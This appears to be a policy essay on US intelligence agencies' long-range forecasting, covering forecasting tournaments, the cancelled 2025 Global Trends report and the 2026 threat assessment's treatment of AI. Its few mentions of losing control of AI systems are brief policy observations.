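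The agencies' prediction market also proved more accurate than their written reports when Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the two in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that many analysts had contributed to. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities the wording implied. On average, the market was 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the reports were 42 points away.

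Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion. One reason for caution about the original figures is that the readers' own opinions somewhat influenced the probabilities they drew from the reports. Both methods also overestimated how likely events were. Only about 18 of the 99 events occurred, so someone who gave every event a probability of zero would have been off by only about 18 percentage points on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging unsquared errors favours categorical answers, but it suggests that neither group thought enough about how rarely dramatic events happen.

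The readers' disagreements matter more for *Global Trends*. In 22 of the 83 cases where two or more people read the same report, their estimates of the probability it implied differed by at least 50 percentage points. Kent had found a spread of 60 points among his colleagues in 1951. Six decades later, experienced analysts still read very different odds into the same careful prose, even in reports meant to forecast something.

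The study also found that when readers moved away from a report's forecast after studying its account of the causes at work, they ended up closer to the truth in 32 of 37 cases. Readers can learn something from written analysis, including scenarios, that they cannot learn from a number.

### Accuracy at longer range

The questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for about 100 days on average, and none stayed open longer than 418 days. *Global Trends 2040*, by contrast, looked 19 years ahead. Accuracy in the tournament fell noticeably even within a few months. The next table gives Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

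| Forecasters | Forecasts from the first week | From the middle two weeks | From the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week after a question opened, untrained people working alone did only slightly better than someone who always said 50 percent. The superforecasters did much better, but their scores also depended heavily on how soon the question would be resolved.

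The evidence for longer periods is thinner and more discouraging. Before the IARPA tournament, Tetlock had collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts, some about events up to five years away. In a class that Edge (2015) published, he said that at five years it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The forecasters who did so were no more accurate than a simple rule for extending past trends. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters' accuracy declines to guesswork at three to five years.

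So the tournament does not show that anyone can give reliable odds for a particular political event in 2040. This is a serious argument for the council's practice, but the council did not follow that practice consistently, because it claimed reasonable confidence in its technology projections for the same period. Some long forecasts do succeed, such as the agencies' 1995 forecast about missiles, for which analysts could draw on decades of earlier programmes. If analysts know very little about a future, they can tell an official more than "plausible" by giving a wide range or by saying openly that they have no basis for odds, as Kent wanted.

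### Joining scenarios to short-range questions

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to use short-range forecasting skill on long-range problems. Analysts would write scenarios in the usual way. For each scenario, they would then write several questions about events in the next few months or years, choosing events that would be more likely if the world were heading towards that scenario. Skilled forecasters would estimate the probability of each event and keep updating their estimates, and the analysts would revise the scenarios as answers came in.

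Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it meant. The question "Will AI become powerful?" fails this test. A question passes if it names a measurable result, a date and a source that will settle the answer.

Their example used four futures for China in 2050 from a RAND report, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". To test for "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. They also suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its state television network would have more African viewers than Voice of America.

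Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements before an attack. Scoblic and Tetlock claim that sets of forecasting questions have several advantages over these lists. Precise wording prevents analysts from deciding afterwards that an ambiguous event was the sign they had expected. Varied questions keep one striking event from counting for too much. Forecasters also give odds on a sign before it appears, so officials can learn from a change in the odds.

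Choosing good signs is the hard part. An event is useful as a sign only if it is clearly more likely in one future than in the others, and someone has to judge how much more likely. The growth question was precise, but by 2020 few people expected the Chinese economy to grow by 10 percent in any normal year, and in 2023 it grew by about 5 percent. Because people already expected the answer to be "no", they could learn little from it about 2050.

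### When is a "plausible" AI future worth preparing for?

Suppose officials are considering a programme to prepare for transformative AI by 2040. The programme costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 20 units if transformative AI arrives by then. Its expected saving is 20 times the probability of that happening, so it is worth funding if the probability is above 5 percent. At 2 percent the expected saving is only 0.4 units, and at 10 percent it is 2. A scenario described as "plausible" could easily have a probability above or below 5 percent.

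Suppose the analysts' best estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 10 percent. They choose a sign to watch for over the next two years, such as independent auditors finding that AI does most of the research at a leading AI company. They think the sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the world is on course for transformative AI by 2040, and a 15 percent chance if it is not, so the sign is four times as likely in the first case.

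Before the sign appears, the odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. If it appears, the analysts multiply the odds by four to get 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. If the two years pass without it, the probability falls to just under 5 percent.

The initial probability that the sign will appear is (0.10 × 60) + (0.90 × 15) = 19.5 percent. If new information leads forecasters to raise this to 50 percent, and the information affects the probability of the AI future only by changing the probability of the sign, then the probability of the AI future rises from 10 to about 18 percent before the sign has appeared.

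| What officials know | Probability of transformative AI by 2040 | Average saving, for a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first estimate | 10% | 2.0 |
| Forecasters now give the sign a 50% chance | 18% | 3.6 |
| The sign has appeared | 31% | 6.2 |
| Two years have passed without the sign | Just under 5% | Just under 1 |

All the objections to long-range odds apply to the starting figure of 10 percent. But the method can help people who disagree about that figure. If one official starts at 2 percent and another at 20, they disagree about whether to pay for the programme. Once the sign appears, the first should be at about 7.5 percent and the second at 50, and both should pay. They need to agree roughly on how much the sign should change their estimates, which is a judgment the tournament did not test.

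Analysts can also fool themselves by counting the same evidence twice. Two separate signs, each four times as likely in the AI future as otherwise, would raise that future's probability from 10 percent to 64 percent. If both measure the same advance in software, the second adds much less, and the true figure might be close to 31 percent. Choosing varied questions reduces this risk.

The method works badly when the warning comes too late. If a programme takes five years to set up and the sign appears two years before the AI does, officials have to decide using only the first estimate, however rough. This could well be the normal case for a technology that improves in jumps, and it makes the council's silence about the first estimate more harmful.

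### What the agencies have adopted

No intelligence agency has publicly adopted the full method of linking scenarios to clusters of scored questions. The council published *Global Trends 2040* five months after Scoblic and Tetlock's article, and the report included no probabilities for its scenarios and no dated questions for tracking them. The article probably appeared too late for the council to redesign the report.

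Scoblic and Tetlock noted that the intelligence community had occasionally drawn on forecasting tournaments for its estimates. The community's internal prediction market had thousands of participants, several hundred of them regular, but it closed in 2020. British officials set up their own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, which was inspired by the American ones, according to *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* in Arc Digital.

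The obstacles seem to be mostly institutional. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that the American agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report from experience that many people there resist scientific measurement and prefer to judge analysis by critical review. Their reluctance is understandable, because scoring forecasts gives hostile politicians a list of errors to quote. Scenarios without probabilities avoid this risk because nobody can score them.

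Someone also has to maintain the questions between editions by writing new ones, recruiting forecasters and telling officials when the odds change. The Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the scenarios, was the obvious office for this work, but it closed in 2025.

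## The cancelled 2025 report and the closing of its office

The National Intelligence Council had drafted an eighth edition of *Global Trends* for release in 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cancelled it and closed the Strategic Futures Group. Her office explained the decision in a few lines of a press document and did not publish the draft.

### From draft to cancellation

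Analysts spend months on each edition, largely under the outgoing administration, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. The Senate confirmed Gabbard in February 2025, so she inherited a report that analysts had largely prepared under President Biden.

Gabbard soon clashed with the council over another subject, its 7 April assessment contradicting President Trump's claims about Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The White House had linked the gang to Venezuela's government to justify deporting suspected members. In May Gabbard fired the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, as Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025) reported. By June she had also added layers of approval for reports that several agencies write together, which slowed their publication, according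 to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

On 20 August 2025 ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0", which would shrink the office by more than 40 percent. The news release did not mention *Global Trends*, but ODNI's accompanying *Fact Sheet* announced the report's cancellation and the closing of the Strategic Futures Group. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quoted a letter to staff that day in which Gabbard called the group one of two "hubs for injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work. The other, which she also closed, was the External Research Council, a body of outside advisers set up in late 2024.

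ODNI gave no date for its review of the draft, so Gabbard could have rejected it at any time between February and August.

### The official reasons

ODNI said it dropped the draft because it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" and its authors were promoting political aims that "ran counter" to all of President Trump's national security priorities. It blamed members of a "deep state", officials who supposedly work in secret against the president. It also said that the Strategic Futures Group had neglected its purpose, long-range forecasting, but did not explain how.

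ODNI offered no evidence that an outsider could check. It quoted nothing from the draft, named no rule of Directive 203 that the authors had broken and identified none of the officials it accused. In the same document, it gave a specific example when it accused another office, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, of helping to censor Americans, so lack of space does not fully explain the omissions. ODNI estimated that cutting or merging each of four other bodies would save $7 million to $40 million a year, but gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group.

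Publishing the draft would have let readers judge the accusation themselves, and the council had written the report for the public. Gabbard was willing to publish internal documents in other disputes. Her office used ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026) page to promote a release of communications that it said exposed politicised intelligence work on the origins of COVID-19.

The draft may still have broken the standards. The 2017 edition had strayed into policy advice on retraining and wage subsidies, and the 2025 draft could have gone further. Other accusations of bias from this administration have had some substance. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump, strongly criticises the administration's treatment of analysts in *What They Want to Hear* (2026). But Curlee accepts that a CIA review found real problems in the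 agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, including a rushed timetable. Outsiders knew what that assessment had concluded, though, and a bipartisan Senate committee had examined it and found it sound.

### Climate change and the charge of censorship

Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News. They said the report's material on the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's agenda and its messages in support of fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda. Sullivan had a stake in the argument because analysts had prepared the draft while he was in office. It is unclear whether the other former officials had read the draft.

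Some circumstantial evidence supports their account. The environment was one of the four structural forces in the 2021 edition, so the next edition very probably discussed climate change at length. The annual threat assessment of March 2025 left the subject out, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). Gabbard said she had not told the agencies to avoid it, and that she had focused the assessment on the "most extreme and critical direct threats". The omission suggests that climate change could have caused the quarrel, but it does not show that Gabbard acted in bad faith. An official who sincerely considered climate change a minor threat might also have thought a report that dwelt on it was the work of activists.

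In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest, former senior intelligence officer Paul Pillar described the cancellation as censorship. He argued that the reports are more detached from current policy debates than almost anything else the agencies write, except answers to narrow technical questions such as the range of a foreign artillery piece. They are detached mostly because they look so far ahead, and they identify problems that governments may face without proposing solutions. Pillar wrote that Gabbard's accusations sounded nonsensical to anyone who knew the earlier editions.

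This is a good description of the series as a whole, but it doesn't show what was in the 2025 draft. Pillar also overstated how much a report's long time horizon protects it. A forecast that rising temperatures will ruin harvests in the 2040s bears on decisions about power stations today, because a power station can run for 40 years. A long-range report is useful to policymakers only if it bears on what they should do now, which is also why it can annoy them.

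The word "censorship" is fair if Gabbard rejected the draft because its conclusions were unwelcome. But a director is entitled to reject a badly argued draft, and nobody stopped outside experts from publishing their own views about 2045.

### Does neutrality require agreement with the president?

ODNI's second reason would matter even if the first were correct, because in it ODNI treats conflict with the president's priorities as a fault. Directive 203 bans policy advocacy, but it is unclear whether a report could break that rule just by conflicting with those priorities.

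One can make a case that it could. Voters elect a president to set priorities, and the agencies exist to help carry them out. The law requires the director to make sure that the council satisfies policymakers' needs. Curlee notes that Robert Gates, who later led the review of the 1995 missile Estimate, warned that policymakers would not read analysis that ignored their questions. Analysts can also claim to be objective to hide their opinions. Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, quotes Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy defence secretary, complaining that analysts used their special status to conceal ignorance or policy bias, and that nobody was allowed to question their judgments. On this view, analysts who spend two years on problems the president considers unimportant are pursuing a policy of their own.

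The other view goes back to Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst who tried to assign numerical odds to the words analysts use for likelihood. In a passage that Griffin quotes, Kent wrote that analysts should draw policymakers' attention to "the stubborn fact they may be neglecting", and should analyse alternatives without indicating which to choose. Analysts could not do this if they had to avoid facts that were awkward for the president. Directive 203 also requires analysis to be independent of political consideration.

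Consider a president who wants to sell more natural gas abroad.

| | Fits the president's priority | Conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | World demand for gas will probably grow until 2045 | World demand for gas will probably fall after 2035 |
| **Recommendation** | The United States should build more export terminals | The United States should stop building export terminals |

Under Directive 203, an analyst may make either forecast if the evidence supports it, but should not make either recommendation. The president might even respond to the unwelcome forecast by building terminals faster, to sell as much gas as possible before 2035. Whether a statement conflicts with a priority is therefore a poor test of its neutrality, because the recommendation to build more terminals would pass and an honest forecast would fail.

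The best reply is that analysts can also advocate a policy through what they choose to include. A report could contain only defensible forecasts and still be advocacy, because its authors had left out everything that favoured the president. If a draft conflicted with *all* of a president's priorities, that would be a reason to look for this kind of bias, but it is hard to believe that this draft did. Trump's priorities included migration and competition with China, and earlier editions had treated rising migration and Chinese power as serious challenges for the United States.

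Kent's view fits the directive better. A president may reasonably tell the agencies which subjects to study, and a director could have closed the Strategic Futures Group on the ground that long-range work was a poor use of money. ODNI instead objected that the draft "ran counter" to the president's priorities, which is a complaint about its conclusions, or at least their general direction. A reviewer who suspected bias could have shown it by listing the well-supported forecasts the draft left out.

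### The order to IARPA

In the same document, ODNI said Gabbard had directed IARPA, which had run the forecasting tournament, to invest in "actionable solutions" to near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to the agencies' work. ODNI did not name any programme that would end or give a budget.

A reasonable argument for the order is that agencies have urgent technical problems and much speculative research comes to nothing. But a separate funder is most useful for work with uncertain prospects, because the agencies or their contractors would probably pay anyway for research they could count on from the start. When the forecasting tournament began in 2011, nobody knew that some volunteers would do so well. Under the order, a similar proposal about forecasting AI over ten years would be harder to justify.

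The order, together with the closing of the Strategic Futures Group, made it less likely that anybody in Gabbard's office would link scenarios to scored forecasts, as Scoblic and Tetlock had proposed.

### What the draft said about AI

No public account describes what the 2025 draft said about AI. ODNI did not mention AI in its reasons for dropping the report, and the former officials cited climate change, so there is no evidence that a forecast about AI contributed to the decision.

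The gap is frustrating because the council usually spends about two years on an edition, so the analysts probably began this one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It would have been the first edition written when ordinary people were using AI that could hold a conversation and write computer code. In 2021 the council had projected the spread of familiar kinds of AI and left "runaway AI" out of its scenarios. The new edition would have shown whether rapid progress was enough to change that approach. If it still treated AI mainly as something for states to compete over, that would be strong evidence that the council's habits mattered more than a lack of information. Making AI's abilities a central uncertainty would have shown that the council could adapt, if rather late. A future director could still publish the draft, assuming the office kept a copy.

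### No sign of a revival

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that ODNI or Congress had revived *Global Trends*, reopened the Strategic Futures Group or commissioned a successor.

The council did gain a new unit reflecting the White House's priorities, according to Intelligence Online's *Comment les visées de Trump sur le Groenland transforment l'analyse stratégique* (April 2026). The article's title refers to Trump's designs on Greenland, and there is no indication that the unit took over long-range forecasting.

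The council then lost many of its staff. Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no experience in national security, the acting director. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) report in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that Pulte dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) puts the council's losses at about 20, including some who chose to leave. Those who left included senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. By late July ODNI had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 employees it had when Trump returned to office.

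Many Republicans in Congress and some former intelligence officials wanted a smaller ODNI because they thought it had grown far beyond what lawmakers intended in 2004. Their argument is serious, but ODNI could shrink without closing its only office devoted to the long term. In 2025 ODNI planned to move work on cyber threats, weapons proliferation and foreign influence into the council. With fewer analysts and more urgent work to do, a council chair would find it hard to spare anyone to think 20 years ahead.

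Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026 and has since taken on the White House's AI portfolio, may be more sympathetic. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Clayton wants to return ODNI to its traditional functions. He has removed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files, and cancelled plans for a private dining room and a firing range. The reported changes do not include bringing back *Global Trends*.

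The House intelligence committee passed a bill in July 2026 that would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The officer would advise the director and might press for long-range work on AI, but would not replace a published report. The committee writes most of its annual bill in private, and the agencies could be doing similar work in secret, so the lack of public news does not prove that nothing is being done.

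Restoring the old schedule would mean publishing between the November 2028 election and the January 2029 inauguration. To meet that date, a team working for two years would have to start around the beginning of 2027. It would also have to find new authors and outside contributors, some of whom might hesitate after what happened to the last draft.

### What would have protected the report?

The council's caution about US politics did not prevent the cancellation of the 2025 edition. The draft may have been less cautious than its predecessors, in which case we can learn little about the custom from its cancellation. But if the former officials are right, the trouble came from climate change, a subject the council could discuss without mentioning an American party or election. A president can have strong views on almost any important subject, and analysts cannot avoid all such subjects. AI could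 easily become one, since a president who had promised that it would make the country rich would not welcome a forecast that it will destroy many jobs or escape human control.

Agreement among the agencies might have helped protect *Global Trends*, which lacked it, because a director who drops a coordinated text has to overrule every agency that approved it. But several agencies had approved the Venezuela assessment, and that did not save Collins's job.

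A legal requirement would have given *Global Trends* firmer protection. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which looks mainly at the next year, responds to a law that Congress passed for the 2021 fiscal year, so a director who refused to produce the assessment would be defying Congress. The council published *Global Trends* because successive officials chose to, and Gabbard could stop it without anyone's permission. Congress could require a long-range report as well, but a director could obey that law and still leave out a subject, as happened when the 2025 threat assessment omitted climate change.

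Curlee proposes that Congress write the analytic standards into law. Directors who recall or substantially revise an assessment would also have to explain why in writing to the intelligence committees, with any dissents preserved. These changes would make it harder to use the standards as a pretext. To help in a case like this one, the rule would also have to cover finished drafts that a director refuses to publish.

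A simpler protection is to publish earlier. After the elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016, when the presidency changed parties, the council released its report before the new president took office. It missed that date in 2021, but the Biden administration let the report appear. The 2017 edition came out days before Trump's first term began and the 2021 edition weeks after it ended, so the 2025 draft was the first that needed approval from a director he had appointed.

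## Assessing AI made in the United States: the 2026 threat assessment and a new task force

Since ODNI cancelled *Global Trends*, the annual threat assessment has been the intelligence agencies' main public statement of their views on AI. The agencies exist to study foreigners, but most of the leading AI developers are American companies. Analysts trying to forecast what the world's most capable AI will do next year may therefore find it legally easier to collect information on a laboratory in Hangzhou than on one in San Francisco.

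The problem affects even officials who care only about China. Suppose analysts learn through excellent spying that by the middle of 2028 a Chinese company will have a system that can do a month of a programmer's work. China would be about 18 months behind if American companies reach that point at the end of 2026, but ahead if they reach it at the start of 2029. The president cannot learn from spying on China which of these is true.

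### What agencies may learn about an American company

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the main rules for intelligence work that involves Americans. Its definition of a "United States person" includes any corporation incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Under the order, OpenAI and Google therefore have much the same protection from the intelligence agencies as an individual citizen.

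Agencies may collect, keep and pass on information about a US person only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and only if it falls into one of the order's categories. Of the two categories that matter most for AI, one covers information that is public or that a company agrees to share, and the other covers foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which can include information about companies. Information about an American company's sale of chips to a foreign government could count as foreign intelligence, but its engineers' hopes for their next model generally would not, since they concern neither foreigners nor terrorism.

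Inside the United States, the FBI collects most of the intelligence. Other agencies may not collect foreign intelligence there to learn about Americans' domestic activities, and they need special authority to secretly place someone in an American organisation. A 2014 law generally stops agencies from keeping private communications for more than five years if no participant consented to the collection. In reports based on intercepted messages, agencies normally replace an American company's name with a phrase such as "a US company".

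Analysts have more freedom than collectors, because the National Security Act's broader definition of national intelligence surely covers AI. An analyst with an authorised purpose can read a company's published research and forecast what the company will build.

The limits on collection still matter, because agencies rely heavily on sources they cannot use against an American laboratory. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) says that over 60 percent of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's regular intelligence summary, draw at least partly on Section 702. This surveillance programme makes American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in April 2026, but a court has certified the programme until March 2027. Agencies would have to assess American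 AI mainly from open sources, meaning public or commercially available information, but these supply only 20 percent of the brief, and the committee complains that agencies have long treated them as second-rate.

| Route | What analysts could learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Research papers, test scores, prices, spending on data centres | Companies reveal little about unfinished systems |
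| Voluntary sharing | Plans, internal test results, security problems | The company chooses what to share and can stop |
| Buying and using AI | How well a system does intelligence work | The system already exists by then |
| Counterintelligence | What foreign spies try to steal, and from whom | The aim is to protect the company, not to assess its technology |
| Other departments | Whatever a regulator can make companies report | Confidentiality rules and changes of policy |

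The government has recently strengthened two of these routes, purchasing and counterintelligence. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), a memorandum that President Trump signed in June called for deeper partnerships with AI companies. It also directed agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that agencies are to adapt the best commercial systems for their own missions. David Feith made the underlying argument in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He argued that much of America's most sensitive technology used to be in government laboratories and classified programmes, but an extraordinary share is now in private companies, so security institutions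 should follow it there.

Feith was writing about keeping Chinese spies out. An agency will learn which models are most worth stealing if it does this well, and how well AI works if it buys some, but neither job requires it to forecast what the next models will do.

Other departments have sometimes known more about American AI than the intelligence agencies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Intelligence analysts could have learned a good deal from those reports, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

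There are good reasons to limit what agencies collect. A president in a dispute with an AI company could otherwise use the CIA to find out its weaknesses, and the domestic spying exposed in the 1970s shows that presidents have wanted to use agencies in this way. Companies would also worry about trade secrets, since the same agencies buy from their competitors. The House Intelligence Committee insisted that the agencies should not copy the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, even to compete with them. But Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, objected to where the line between foreign and domestic threats is drawn. He told the committee it was "a dangerous anachronism" that the National Counterterrorism Center, the government's main body for analysing terrorism, could not act against domestic terrorists.

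The law only partly explains the agencies' approach to AI. It would prevent them from secretly obtaining a company's internal test results, but they could still legally publish a forecast based on public information.

### AI in the March 2026 threat assessment

The AI section of the 2026 assessment is less than 400 words. In it, ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and presents it mainly as a contest for leadership. The United States leads in AI innovation, including the design of advanced chips, and gains a "first-mover advantage" from staying ahead. China, the most capable competitor, has a large talent pool, extensive data and government money, and aims to overtake the United States by 2030.

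The only date in the section is China's own target, and the analysts do not estimate how likely China is to meet it. They also use none of Directive 203's phrases for probability, which appear often in the sections on missiles, migration and terrorism.

The analysts say even less about what AI will be able to do. They describe generative AI as models that create text, images, video and audio, which would have been a fair summary in 2023. They expect AI's impact on all industries to increase "during the coming years", and they say it could help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They do not mention AI that carries out long tasks by itself or helps to build its successors, and they do not say how capable AI might be in one year or five.

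The 2026 threat assessment says that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that some uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before those uses spread. It is good to see this recommendation in an official threat assessment, but such an assessment should also tell readers how likely people are to lose control, what sort of system they might lose control of, and what the early signs would be.

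The analysts handle uncertainty better in the neighbouring section on quantum computing, which is about as short. They name a specific danger, a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption that protects banking and government secrets. They say that nobody has built one and that the timing is unclear, and they list some of the obstacles. An official who reads this at least knows what event to watch for. The analysts could have named a similar event in the AI section, such as AI doing most of the research at a leading AI company, even if they had no idea when it would happen.

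The section names no AI developer, American or foreign. Elsewhere, the analysts discuss Ukraine's use of Starlink, an American company's satellite internet service, so the omission does not look like a general ban on mentioning American business.

### Why missiles get a forecast to 2035

The assessment deals primarily with the next year, which could be a defense of its AI section, but the analysts looked much further ahead when they wrote about missiles. They projected that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, which implies growth of about 20 percent a year for nine years. They also judged that Iran, before the recent US military campaign against it, had rockets from which it could develop a usable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to. In other sections, they looked five years ahead or to the end of the decade.

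Missiles are easier to forecast than AI because satellites can photograph factories and test sites, and missiles can be counted, whereas there is no agreed unit for an AI system's ability. These difficulties justify a forecast with a wide range and low confidence more than they justify no forecast, especially as outside organisations were already measuring how quickly AI was improving. The missile forecast could turn out to be as wrong as some of the forecasts of 1999, but people will be able to check it in 2035.

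The analysts could also have made a conditional forecast about AI, as they did for Iran. For example, they could have estimated when Chinese companies would match today's best American systems if the United States kept its controls on chip exports, and when they would if it lifted the controls.

Such a forecast would involve American policy, which *Global Trends* usually approached with caution. The 2026 assessment is not always so cautious. In its foreword, ODNI calls border enforcement "especially successful due to President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border" and cites sharp falls in migrant encounters and fentanyl seizures. A later section credits the president with reducing nuclear tensions between India and Pakistan.

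An analyst may properly judge whether a US policy has affected a threat, and here there are numbers to support the judgment. Encounters with migrants on the southwest border were 83.8 percent lower in January 2026 than a year earlier. The main text is also more careful than the foreword, saying that foreigners' *perceptions* of stricter policies contributed to the fall and that the underlying causes of migration remain largely unchanged.

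If analysts can assess how border policy affects migration, they can assess how export controls, research funding or rules for power stations affect AI. It is less clear that they could publish an unwelcome answer. The border judgment was favorable to a president's signature policy, so it is weak evidence of whether they could have published a finding that the policy had failed.

### The House committee and the "failure of imagination"

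The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that they revealed a failure of imagination, among other failures. In a report released on 31 August 2026 for the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee reviewed what had become of the commission's recommendations and asked whether the agencies were ready for the threats of the next 25 years.

The report's direct comparison between AI and the period before the attacks comes from a witness, Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor who was the Biden administration's special adviser on AI (Defense One, 2026). He testified that before 2001 the government had not taken seriously a threat that "did not fit existing categories" and had not connected information scattered across institutions. He said AI presents "a similar kind of challenge", with the technology moving faster than institutions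 are adapting and the most important evidence about it in private companies.

The committee quoted Buchanan with approval but drew a narrower conclusion. It said that policymakers and agencies must move quickly enough to stay ahead of "AI-enabled threats", such as adversaries using AI for hacking and propaganda. The committee used the phrase "failure of imagination" in its own voice only at the end, where it warned about new kinds of attack in general.

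The committee's recommendation on AI has the same limits. The committee worries that advanced models could help terrorists and other rogue actors build weapons of mass destruction, which it lists among "Black Swan" risks, meaning rare events with very large effects. It admits that no single approach will solve this problem, and asks the agencies and policymakers to "carefully consider" how to prevent it. It also wants the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster.

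This is a serious danger, but it fits existing categories well. The attacker is a terrorist, the weapon is biological or chemical, and AI is a new way to get it. Buchanan's comparison applies better to dangers that no agency is clearly responsible for, such as an American company losing control of its system, or gaining so much power from it that the government could no longer control the company. The committee does not discuss these dangers in its recommendations.

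Nobody could accuse the committee of ignoring AI. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimates that about a tenth of its roughly 56 pages concern the subject. Some of its other proposals would also help with foresight:

- The agencies should talk to more companies, including technology companies, partly to learn what threats those companies see.
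- They should study when and why their past assessments were right, as well as why others were wrong.
- Congress should give more money to bodies that develop new technology for the agencies, including IARPA, which Gabbard had told to concentrate on near-term problems.

The committee also recalled the 9/11 Commission's advice to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The methods it mentioned included red teams and lists of warning signs. An office that writes long-range scenarios is one way to make imagination routine. The committee listed the closing of the Strategic Futures Group among ODNI's 2025 changes, but none of its 20 recommendations calls for replacing the group.

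### The Super Intelligence Force

Five weeks later, Trump gave the Director of National Intelligence a direct role in American AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the president announced the task force on 4 October. Its name reflects his attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Days earlier, he had hosted the heads of leading AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

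President Trump wrote on social media that the task force would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". This is close to a definition of transformative AI, and intelligence agencies had not yet put it so plainly in any public forecast.

The other members named by the Associated Press are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators.

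Accounts differ on who leads the task force. The Associated Press reported that Clayton leads it, but Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that Clayton and the FTC chairman would both head it. Later coverage describes Clayton as the chair.

The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

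The group first met on 15 October. It adopted a charter (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and set up protocols, committees and a study of risks (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of any findings.

Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington for the work so far. The group was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton is well suited to this, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. But persuading companies to behave responsibly is a regulator's job, quite different from estimating what their technology will do.

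### Closing the gap, or judging one's own policy

Clayton's double role could solve the problem of the laboratory in San Francisco, and it puts him in a better position than any previous director to compare the United States with China. He can learn what Chinese companies are doing from the intelligence agencies and ask American companies the same questions through the task force. The FTC can require companies to file reports about their business, and in 2024 it used this power to question OpenAI, Anthropic and some of the large technology companies that had invested in them.

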